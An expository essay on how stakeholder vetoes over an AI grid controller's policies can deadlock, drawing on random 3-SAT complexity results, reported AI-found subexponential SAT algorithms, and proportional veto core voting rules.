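For the grid system, four steps prove that no policy satisfies every veto. The grid company rejects self-shutdown without sign-off, and the regulator rejects having neither, so their vetoes together require sign-off. Likewise, the investigator's and the insurer's vetoes together require a log. The union rejects a log combined with sign-off, so requiring sign-off rules out a log. This contradicts the requirement for a log. The proof is short enough to read out at a meeting, and it shows each stakeholder how their veto contributes to the deadlock.

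Random formulas just above the threshold have no short resolution proof that they are unsatisfiable. Caragiannis and colleagues cite a theorem by Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi that when the number of three-choice clauses is proportional to n, resolution proofs are almost surely exponentially long. Eli Ben-Sasson and Avi Wigderson proved a similar result for up to about n³ᐟ²⁻ᵋ clauses, for any ε > 0. Backtracking solvers effectively build a resolution proof whenever they report that a formula has no solution, so they need exponential time on these formulas.

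Part of the difficulty is that no small group of demands is to blame. If every group of s clauses involves at least s different choices, the designers can give each clause a choice of its own and set that choice to satisfy it. The expected number of groups of s clauses that fit within s choices is at most

(em/s)ˢ · (en/s)ˢ · (s/n)³ˢ = (e²ms/n²)ˢ.

The first factor bounds the number of groups of s clauses, the second bounds the number of sets of choices, and the third bounds the chance that all s clauses involve only choices in a given set. With 1,000 choices and 4,500 clauses, the expected numbers for groups of up to 20 clauses add up to less than 0.002. A large formula with 4.5 clauses per choice almost surely has no solution, but the probability is more than 99.8% that every group of 20 of these 4,500 clauses can be satisfied together.

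### Faster proofs need many more clauses

Deadlocks become easier to prove as the number of clauses grows. Caragiannis and colleagues describe a simple method for three-choice clauses, which is to try both values of one design choice. Each value satisfies about half of the clauses that mention the choice and reduces the other half, about 3m/(2n) clauses, to clauses on two choices. Two-choice clauses almost surely contradict each other once they outnumber the choices, and a computer can check this quickly. Both values therefore fail once m exceeds about 2n²/3. For 1,000 choices, that is about 667,000 clauses, or about 156 times the predicted threshold.

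Uriel Feige and Eran Ofek reduced the number of clauses required to a constant times n³ᐟ², using a spectral method, which examines the eigenvalues of matrices built from the formula. For n = 1,000 choices, that is about 31,600 times the constant.

Newer work has not lowered this limit. *Strong Refutation for Random Quantum 3-SAT at Constant Density* (Chan and Xu, October 2026) still gives about n¹ᐟ² clauses per variable, or n³ᐟ² in total, as the lowest density at which a polynomial-time algorithm can strongly refute ordinary random 3-SAT. A strong refutation proves that no policy satisfies many more than seven-eighths of the clauses, the share a random policy satisfies when k = 3. Chan and Xu strongly refute a quantum version of 3-SAT at constant density, but their method relies on a property of quantum constraints that ordinary clauses lack.

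For longer clauses, the known limit for strong refutation is about nᵏᐟ² clauses. With 1,000 choices and k = 10, that is about 10¹⁵ clauses, whereas solutions should run out near 709,000. *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs* (2026) reports that the algorithms known below nᵏᐟ² are faster than trying every policy but still take more than polynomial time, and that researchers conjecture no efficient one exists. *Searching for Falsified Clause in Random (log n)-CNFs is Hard* (2025) describes a related conjecture by Feige that no polynomial-time algorithm can prove that typical random formulas have no solution, however large the constant density.

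A short proof might also exist without anyone being able to find it. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) treats whether short certificates exist and whether they can be found efficiently as separate questions. It also cites a lower bound for sum-of-squares algorithms, a powerful family of methods based on convex optimisation. On random k-XOR (XOR-SAT with k choices per constraint), these algorithms need about nᵏᐟ² constraints to find a refutation in polynomial time.

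This matters for guaranteed safe AI, where a verifier might have to tell stakeholders that their demands conflict. A failed search doesn't prove that they do, just as the language models' failures in Vasileva's tests don't show that any of the constraints were incompatible. The threshold theorems don't prove it either, because a real list of demands isn't randomly generated and may permit a policy that nobody has noticed. A veto holder asked to give way could reasonably demand a proof, but producing one may be impossible in practice.

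Demands for a minimum expected return avoid this problem, because linear programming can settle whether they conflict.

### What the end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula on n variables in 2^(εn) steps. Hundreds of results on the difficulty of other problems depend on it.

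AI systems refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that an internal Claude model found on 16 October without human input. The expression 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. Anthropic has formalised the result in the proof checker Lean. OpenAI independently published a similar algorithm. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the running time is

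2^O(n log log n/√log n).

Both algorithms count the solutions, so a count of zero proves that none exists. For large enough n, they would be faster than any solver that relies on resolution, because resolution proofs for random 3-SAT grow like 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's methods using an example with the same form as two of the grid vetoes. The insurer wants a log or self-shutdown, and the regulator wants sign-off or self-shutdown. Five of the eight policies satisfy both. Because both demands involve self-shutdown, we can't count the ways to meet each one separately and multiply.

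The method replaces self-shutdown in the regulator's demand with a blend of (1 − T) parts self-shutdown and T parts sign-off. At T = 1, the regulator's demand depends only on sign-off, so the two demands can be counted separately. There are three ways to satisfy the insurer and one to satisfy the regulator, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. As T varies, the total follows a straight line with slope −2, so it must be 5 at T = 0, where the regulator's demand is unchanged. Larger problems produce a curve instead of a line, and the algorithm must calculate enough values and slopes to reconstruct it.

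None of this helps with a formula that anyone could write down, so an AI system with a thousand design choices is no easier to analyse than before. Dias and Lima calculate that for random 3-SAT at the threshold, OpenAI's sharpest proof guarantees an improvement over trying every policy only if log₂ n exceeds 5 × 10¹¹, where n is the number of design choices. Writing n in binary would then take more than 500 billion digits. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, finds that OpenAI's algorithm searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of the type Anthropic used give no gain on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, whatever the constants.

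Brunner and colleagues propose replacing the refuted hypothesis with an older one, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. It implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below 1. The new running times are consistent with this, because n log log n/√log n eventually exceeds n^c for every such c. Many earlier hardness results therefore survive with slightly weaker exponents.

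Whether P equals NP also remains open. Proving them equal would require an algorithm with a polynomial running time, such as n³, and the new bounds are far from polynomial.

### Checking instructions for a consistent reading

An AI system may face a satisfiability problem before it looks for a policy. Its instructions can be ambiguous, so it may have to check whether an interpretation is consistent with a set of constraints. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) reports a proof that a simplified version of this task is NP-complete.

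The proof translates any 3-SAT formula into a set of instructions. Each variable becomes an ambiguous term with two possible meanings, and each clause becomes a constraint on those meanings. In the grid system's rulebook, for example, "incident" might or might not include near misses, and "operator" might or might not include contractors. A consistent reading of the instructions exists exactly when the formula has a solution. So a fast method for checking whether any such set of instructions has a consistent reading would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

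Young concludes that any practical system that makes these judgements quickly must rely on heuristics, which leave some cases unverified. Assuming P ≠ NP, that conclusion follows for a system that must handle every possible set of instructions, but it applies much less to any particular rulebook. For example, a rulebook with 20 ambiguous terms, each with two meanings, has about a million readings, and a computer can check them one by one.

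### The cost of reaching agreement

Even if an acceptable policy exists, the stakeholders may need to communicate a great deal before they agree on what it would do. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies s agents, including humans and AI systems, who exchange messages about t tasks. For each task, the agents estimate the expected value of an objective, such as the safety of a grid controller. They agree if, with probability above 1 − δ, their estimates differ by at most ε.

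If the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, Nayebi proves that they can agree after a number of messages of order

ts²D + t³s⁷/(ε²δ²),

where D is the number of possible states in the largest task. A task described by 20 yes/no features has about a million states, and each further feature doubles that number. Much of the cost comes from the agents' different starting beliefs. Nayebi cites an earlier result by Scott Aaronson that two agents who start with the same beliefs need only about 1/(δε²) messages for one task, regardless of D. With ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 1,000 messages, up to a constant factor.

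Nayebi also proves a lower bound showing that no protocol can avoid the overhead of scaling to exponentially many tasks or agents, even though the agents cooperate and are certain to be able to agree. When the agents have limited computing power and noisy messages, the guarantees worsen exponentially with the number of agents, the number of tasks and the size of the task space.

Agreement in this sense also doesn't imply acceptance. Two stakeholders can agree that a policy will cause one outage a year, and one of them may still veto it. The bounds therefore apply only to the effort of settling the facts, before anyone decides whether to veto the policy.

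Nayebi's upper bound grows quickly with the number of parties who must agree and the number of separate questions they must settle, which is a reason to limit both. If a panel grows from five members and three questions to fifty members and thirty questions, the bound's first term becomes a thousand times as large and its second ten billion times as large.

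## Can vetoes be limited so that some policy always survives?

Because a deadlock can be hard to prove once it has happened, designers may prefer to prevent one by limiting how much of the menu each stakeholder may reject. If each of s stakeholders may reject less than a 1/s share of the policies, at least one policy always survives. This follows from the union bound, which says that the share of policies rejected by at least one stakeholder is no more than the sum of the shares each stakeholder rejects. If vetoes overlap, even more policies survive.

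Under this limit, each of the five holders in the original grid example could have rejected only one of the eight policies instead of two, so at least three policies would have survived.

The guarantee holds even if the stakeholders' vetoes are correlated, opposed or designed to cause a deadlock, but it allows far fewer vetoes than the independent model does. It covers twenty holders if each rejects less than 5% of the menu. In the independent model with a million policies, the break-even number of holders who each reject 5% is about 270. A three-choice clause rejects an eighth of all policies, so the union bound guarantees a surviving policy for at most seven such clauses, no matter how many design choices there are.

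### Proportional vetoes

If 100 stakeholders share veto power equally, each can reject less than 1% of the policies. But forty stakeholders with the same objection could each reject different policies, and together reject nearly 40%. In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin turned this idea into a rule for coalitions, the proportional veto. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) defines the rule so that a coalition of t out of s stakeholders may reject fewer than Nt/s of the N policies. The coalition blocks a policy if it can reject everything except some policies that all its members prefer to that one. The policies that no coalition blocks form the proportional veto core.

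Suppose four stakeholders must choose how much control an AI system will have over a power grid. They have five options. Under "manual", operators do all the switching. Under "advice", the system only makes recommendations. Under "sign-off", it acts once an operator approves. Under "override", it acts at once, but an operator can reverse the action. Under "full", it acts alone.

| Stakeholder | Ranking, from best to worst |
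|---|---|
| Union | manual, advice, sign-off, override, full |
| Regulator | advice, sign-off, manual, override, full |
| Insurer | sign-off, override, full, advice, manual |
| Grid company | full, override, sign-off, advice, manual |

With five policies and four stakeholders, a coalition can strike out as many policies as it has members. The union alone can block "full", and the grid company alone can block "manual". The union and the regulator both prefer three policies to "override", so together they can block it by striking out "override" and the one remaining policy. The insurer and the grid company can block "advice" in the same way. No coalition can block "sign-off", so it is the only policy in the core.

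The core is never empty, which can be shown by having the stakeholders take turns striking out policies. Each strikes out just under a 1/s share of the menu, starting with the remaining policies they like least, and may strike out part of a policy if the numbers don't divide evenly. Suppose part of policy c survives, but a coalition of t stakeholders could block c. Then the group of policies that they don't all prefer to c, which includes c itself, makes up less than a t/s share of the menu. No member would have struck out a policy they preferred to c while any of c remained, so all the coalition's strikes fell within this group. Those strikes add up to almost t/s of the menu, which is enough to remove the whole group, so no part of c could have survived.

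Moulin also proved that if coalitions get larger shares, there may be no policy left. Suppose five stakeholders rank five policies as ABCDE, BCDEA, CDEAB, DEABC and EABCD. The proportional rule lets two stakeholders out of five strike out only one policy. If they could strike out two, the first two stakeholders could block E by removing A and E, because they both prefer all the remaining policies, B, C and D, to E. The rankings are symmetrical, so other pairs could block A, B, C and D in the same way, and no policy would survive.

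In earlier sections, adding a veto holder could never enlarge the safe set. Under a proportional veto, each newcomer reduces everyone else's share of the veto power. If an investigator with the regulator's ranking joins the four stakeholders above, two stakeholders together can veto only one policy, so the insurer and the grid company can no longer block "advice". A lone stakeholder can veto nothing unless there are more policies than stakeholders. In a country of five million people choosing among a million policies, no citizen would have an individual veto.

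### Weights, fallbacks and costs

If each stakeholder can veto only a fixed share of the menu, what they can block depends on which policies are listed. Suppose five stakeholders face ten policies, one of which is dangerous. Any one stakeholder can veto the dangerous policy. But if its supporters replace it with ten slightly different versions, the menu has 19 policies, and one stakeholder can veto only three of those versions.

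Weights can solve this problem. Rossi (2026), in *Regularizing the Veto Core*, describes a general version that gives weights to both stakeholders and options, and lets a coalition strike out options whose total weight is less than its own. Some option always survives, whatever the weights. The ten versions could share the weight of a single policy, which would let one stakeholder strike out all of them. A regulator could also have 40% of the voting weight, and four other stakeholders 15% each. Rossi shows that every option needs a positive weight, however small, or the rule may select an option that everyone ranks below another.

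Designers may also want a ranked list, in case their first choice proves impractical. In *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*, Micha and Kizilkaya (2026) multiply a coalition's share of stakeholders by (N − r + 1)/N when it objects to a policy in place r, where N is the number of policies. With ten policies, 40% of stakeholders who agree on their least-liked policies can keep the bottom three out of first place and the bottom two out of the top five. A stronger version also limits how many policies from a set the coalition opposes can appear near the top.

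Protecting minorities can leave everyone else worse off. Suppose that stakeholders and policies are points in a space, and that stakeholders prefer policies closer to them. No deterministic rule that uses only rankings can guarantee a total distance below three times the minimum. For the proportional veto core, Rossi reports a worst-case ratio of 2N − 1, where N is the number of policies, which gives 9 for five policies and 199 for a hundred. *k-Approval Veto* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2025) offers a compromise that weights each policy by how many stakeholders rank it among their top j choices. By Rossi's bounds, the worst-case ratio is then 2j + 1 for j below N, so j = 1 achieves the lowest possible ratio of 3, while larger values of j give minorities more protection.

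Ianovski and Kondratev reduce finding the core to calculating the maximum flow through a network, which avoids checking every coalition and takes polynomial time in the numbers of stakeholders and policies. But a system with dozens of yes/no design choices has too many policies to list, let alone rank.

### Shares of a continuous menu

When policies vary continuously, there is no finite list to divide. Alamdari and colleagues measure a share of the menu by its volume in the occupancy polytope, which represents each policy by how often the system takes each action in each state. A coalition of t stakeholders blocks a policy if its members all prefer every policy in some region that fills at least

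1 − t/s + ε

of the polytope. Here ε is a small positive tolerance.

The algorithm lets the s stakeholders act in turn. Each sets a minimum expected return that cuts just under 1/s of the original volume from the remaining region. The algorithm finds this minimum by repeatedly halving the range of possible minimums and estimating the volume below the midpoint. After the last stakeholder's turn, a region of positive volume remains, and the algorithm picks the policy there with the highest total return.

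For example, a grid company wanted the controller to act at once on at least 60% of alarms, and a union wanted it to call an operator for at least 60%. No policy could meet both demands. The possible policies range from acting at once on no alarms to acting at once on all of them, and each demand rejects 60% of that range. If each stakeholder could reject only just under half, policies that act at once on about half of all alarms would survive.

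Volume can be a misleading measure of how much a veto protects a stakeholder in many dimensions. Suppose a system faces 1,000 kinds of yes/no choice equally often, and one stakeholder always wants "yes". In a policy drawn uniformly from the polytope, the average rate of "yes" is almost always within two or three percentage points of 50%. Vetoing the worst fifth of the volume therefore guarantees this stakeholder only a 49.2% rate of "yes". Vetoing just the worst 1% still guarantees 47.9%, but demanding 60% would reject nearly every policy.

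When there are three or more stakeholders, the polytope's centre of gravity protects each of them better than a proportional veto, since each likes it at least as much as 1/e, or about 37%, of all policies. Alamdari and colleagues call such a policy q-quantile fair, where q is the share. If ℓ is the number of states times the number of actions, the exact guarantee is

q = ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ−1).

This equals 50% for ℓ = 2 and 44% for ℓ = 3, and it falls towards 1/e as ℓ grows. With twenty stakeholders, a proportional veto guarantees each of them only 5%, but twelve of them acting together could reject almost 60%.

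No larger q works in every case. Suppose a system has three possible responses, and three stakeholders each object to a different one. Every policy uses at least one response at least a third of the time. The stakeholder who objects to that response prefers at least 5/9 of all policies to this one, so the policy does at least as well as at most the other 4/9, which is the guaranteed share for ℓ = 3.

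A particular group of stakeholders may allow a much higher q, and a second algorithm searches for the highest q that group allows. Alamdari and colleagues tested it on their warehouse-monitoring model, with five stakeholders who each cared about a different warehouse. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is zero when all stakeholders have equal returns. The index averaged 0.02 for the second algorithm, 0.29 for a rule that maximised the lowest return, and 0.44 for one that maximised the total. Unlike quantiles, the last two rules depend on the scale each stakeholder uses for rewards.

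### Vetoes that depend on what people accept

Rankings don't show which policies a stakeholder finds acceptable, so the proportional veto can leave only a policy that nobody accepts. Suppose three stakeholders consider policies A, B, C and D. All three find D unacceptable, and each also finds a different one of A, B and C unacceptable and ranks it last. Each stakeholder vetoes their last choice, so only D survives, even though A, B and C were each acceptable to two of the three stakeholders.

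Dong and colleagues adapt the proportional veto to account for which policies stakeholders approve of. Their Disapproval Veto Core (DVC) permits every policy that no coalition blocks. A coalition of t out of s stakeholders blocks a policy if its members all prefer more than a 1 − t/s share of the menu to that policy, and none of them approves of it. The second condition makes blocking harder, so the DVC is never empty. But it doesn't solve the problem above, where it still permits only D.

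The Approval-Weighted Veto Core (AWVC) replaces t/s with t/a, where a is the number of stakeholders who approve of the policy. It also rules out any policy that nobody approves of. If a minority of t objects and everyone else approves, then a = s − t, so the minority can block a share of t/(s − t). This share is 10/90 for a minority of 10% and 40/60 for a minority of 40%. If more than half of the stakeholders disapprove of a policy, t/a exceeds one and they can always block it.

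| Rule | Share that 10% can block | Share that 40% can block | Least approval of a permitted policy | Can be empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVC | 10% | 40% | none required | no |
| AWVC | 11% | 67% | half | yes |
| DVC with doubled shares | 20% | 80% | half | yes |

The AWVC hardly changes the power of small minorities, but it lets large ones block much more. By Moulin's result, any increase in a coalition's veto power beyond its own share brings back the risk of deadlock. In the example with policies A to D, no policy survives under the AWVC.

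Dong and colleagues compared these rules with a simple majority threshold, which permits any option that at least half the voters approve. The table counts the cases in which each rule permitted at least one option of the kind described.

| Dataset | Cases | DVC: option with under half approval | Majority threshold: option that a coalition could block under the DVC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 52 | 50 |
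| Moral Machine | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Kidney allocation | 60 | 60 | 37 |
| Elections | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Synthetic | 600 | 347 | 115 |

The DVC often permits very unpopular options. In a typical election, the least popular option it permitted had 4% approval. The AWVC avoided both problems in every case. However, these counts can't show how often the AWVC deadlocks, because a deadlock, which permits no options at all, also counts as avoiding bad ones.

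Both veto cores can permit other responses even when some response is acceptable to everyone. Of the 175 CoVal cases with at least one such AI response, the DVC also permitted others in 154 and the AWVC in 132. Dong and colleagues therefore add a final step, based on head-to-head comparisons, that keeps only unanimously accepted options whenever any exist. Their general result implies that the same step would work with the DVC. The combined rule would return the safe set when it isn't empty, and otherwise use a rationed veto that always leaves at least one option.

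### Meeting nearly every demand

Designers could instead keep every demand and accept that a few will go unmet. A policy chosen by coin tosses satisfies each three-choice clause with probability 7/8. The average policy therefore satisfies 7/8 of the clauses, and at least one policy does at least that well. This holds for any list of three-choice clauses, random or not. For two-choice clauses, the share is 3/4. In the original grid example, six of the eight policies satisfy four of the five vetoes.

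Just above the satisfiability threshold, the best policy does much better than this. Suppose a system has 1,000 design choices, and some policy satisfies 4,267 random three-choice clauses, the predicted limit. That policy fails each further random clause with probability 1/8. After 100 more clauses, it violates 12 or 13 on average, or about 0.3% of the total, and the best policy violates no more than that. At any given ratio of clauses to design choices above the threshold, the best policy in a large system violates at least a fixed share of the clauses. But Panchenko notes that the limiting number of violations per design choice changes continuously with that ratio and equals zero at the threshold.

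For longer clauses, Achlioptas, Naor and Peres, in *On the Maximum Satisfiability of Random Formulas*, calculate how the number of violations grows. The best policy violates a share x/2ᵏ of the clauses when the clause density is about

2ᵏ ln 2 / (1 − x + x ln x).

The formula becomes more accurate as k increases. With 1,000 design choices and k = 10 choices per clause, the limit for satisfying every clause is about 710,000 clauses. At 10% above that limit, a random policy violates about 760 clauses and the best policy about 14. At twice the limit, a random policy violates about 1,390 and the best policy about 260.

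*Random MAX SAT, Random MAX CUT, and Their Phase Transitions* cites a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a policy for an arbitrary 3-SAT formula that satisfies more than 7/8 of the maximum number of clauses that any policy can satisfy. For random formulas, Achlioptas and colleagues cite an algorithm that achieves 8/9 of that maximum.

A low total can also be unfairly distributed, since the 14 violated clauses might all belong to the same stakeholder. Dong and colleagues tested a rule that minimises the total amount by which an option falls short of the voters' standards. In 95 of the 600 synthetic cases, the rule chose an option that fewer than half of the voters approved.

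Counting violations makes sense when each one causes a limited loss that others can outweigh. But if a veto protects against a catastrophe, a single violation may do more harm than meeting the other 99.7% of demands can make up for. Suppose ten of the 4,367 three-choice clauses above prevent catastrophes. If violations fell at random, the chance of breaking at least one of those ten would be about 3%. With a hundred such clauses, it would be about 25%.

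Designers could require a policy to satisfy every catastrophe clause and violate as few of the others as possible. A hundred random three-choice clauses on 1,000 choices are far below the threshold, so a policy that satisfies all of them almost certainly exists. Deciding which demands count as catastrophe clauses is difficult, because every stakeholder has a reason to describe their own demand as preventing a catastrophe.

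### Red lines and deadlocks

The main objection to rationing vetoes is that it no longer guarantees that anyone's red line will be respected. Suppose the union's hard requirement is that the AI system must never operate a switch. The union can accept only "manual" or "advice", but it can veto just one of the three policies that cross its line, and the rule selects one of the other two, "sign-off". Because the requirement is hard, nothing the union gains elsewhere can make up for this.

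A rationed veto still protects narrow red lines. A clause on ten choices rejects fewer than one policy in a thousand, so a stakeholder with a twentieth of the voting weight can enforce 51 such clauses. Broad requirements need support from more stakeholders. A requirement that rejects half of all policies is secure only if more than half of the stakeholders share it.

But an unlimited veto may guarantee only deadlock. If the union accepts only "manual" and "advice", and the grid company accepts only "override" and "full", no policy passes both vetoes, and whatever system is already running stays in place. If that is an older controller that operates switches by itself, the union's veto preserves what it was meant to prevent. When every available outcome, including inaction, is unacceptable to somebody, no rule can protect everyone. Rationing vetoes at least limits how many options any one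 party can rule out.

This reply doesn't work if doing nothing is itself a safe policy, because then even unlimited vetoes can't empty the safe set. At worst, the parties give up the benefits of a new system, which may be worthwhile if a veto is meant to prevent a catastrophe.

Rationing vetoes can then produce a worse result. Suppose everyone accepts the current policy, "manual", under which operators do all the switching. The grid company and the insurer rank "manual" last, so they must find every other policy acceptable. If the regulator objects only to "override" and "full", then both "manual" and "advice" satisfy everyone. Moulin's rule still selects "sign-off", because it lets the company and the insurer strike out policies they merely dislike. The DVC would permit both "manual" and "advice", and the final step that favours unanimity would then remove "sign-off".

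Unlimited vetoes work better when stakeholders can oppose a change without blocking it. *Mapping Ignorance's Majority with veto rule versus unanimity* summarises work by Laurent Bouton and colleagues on groups that choose between a reform and the status quo, when each member has private, incomplete information about whether the reform is good. Before receiving that information, all members would prefer majority rule with a veto for each member to a rule requiring unanimous support.
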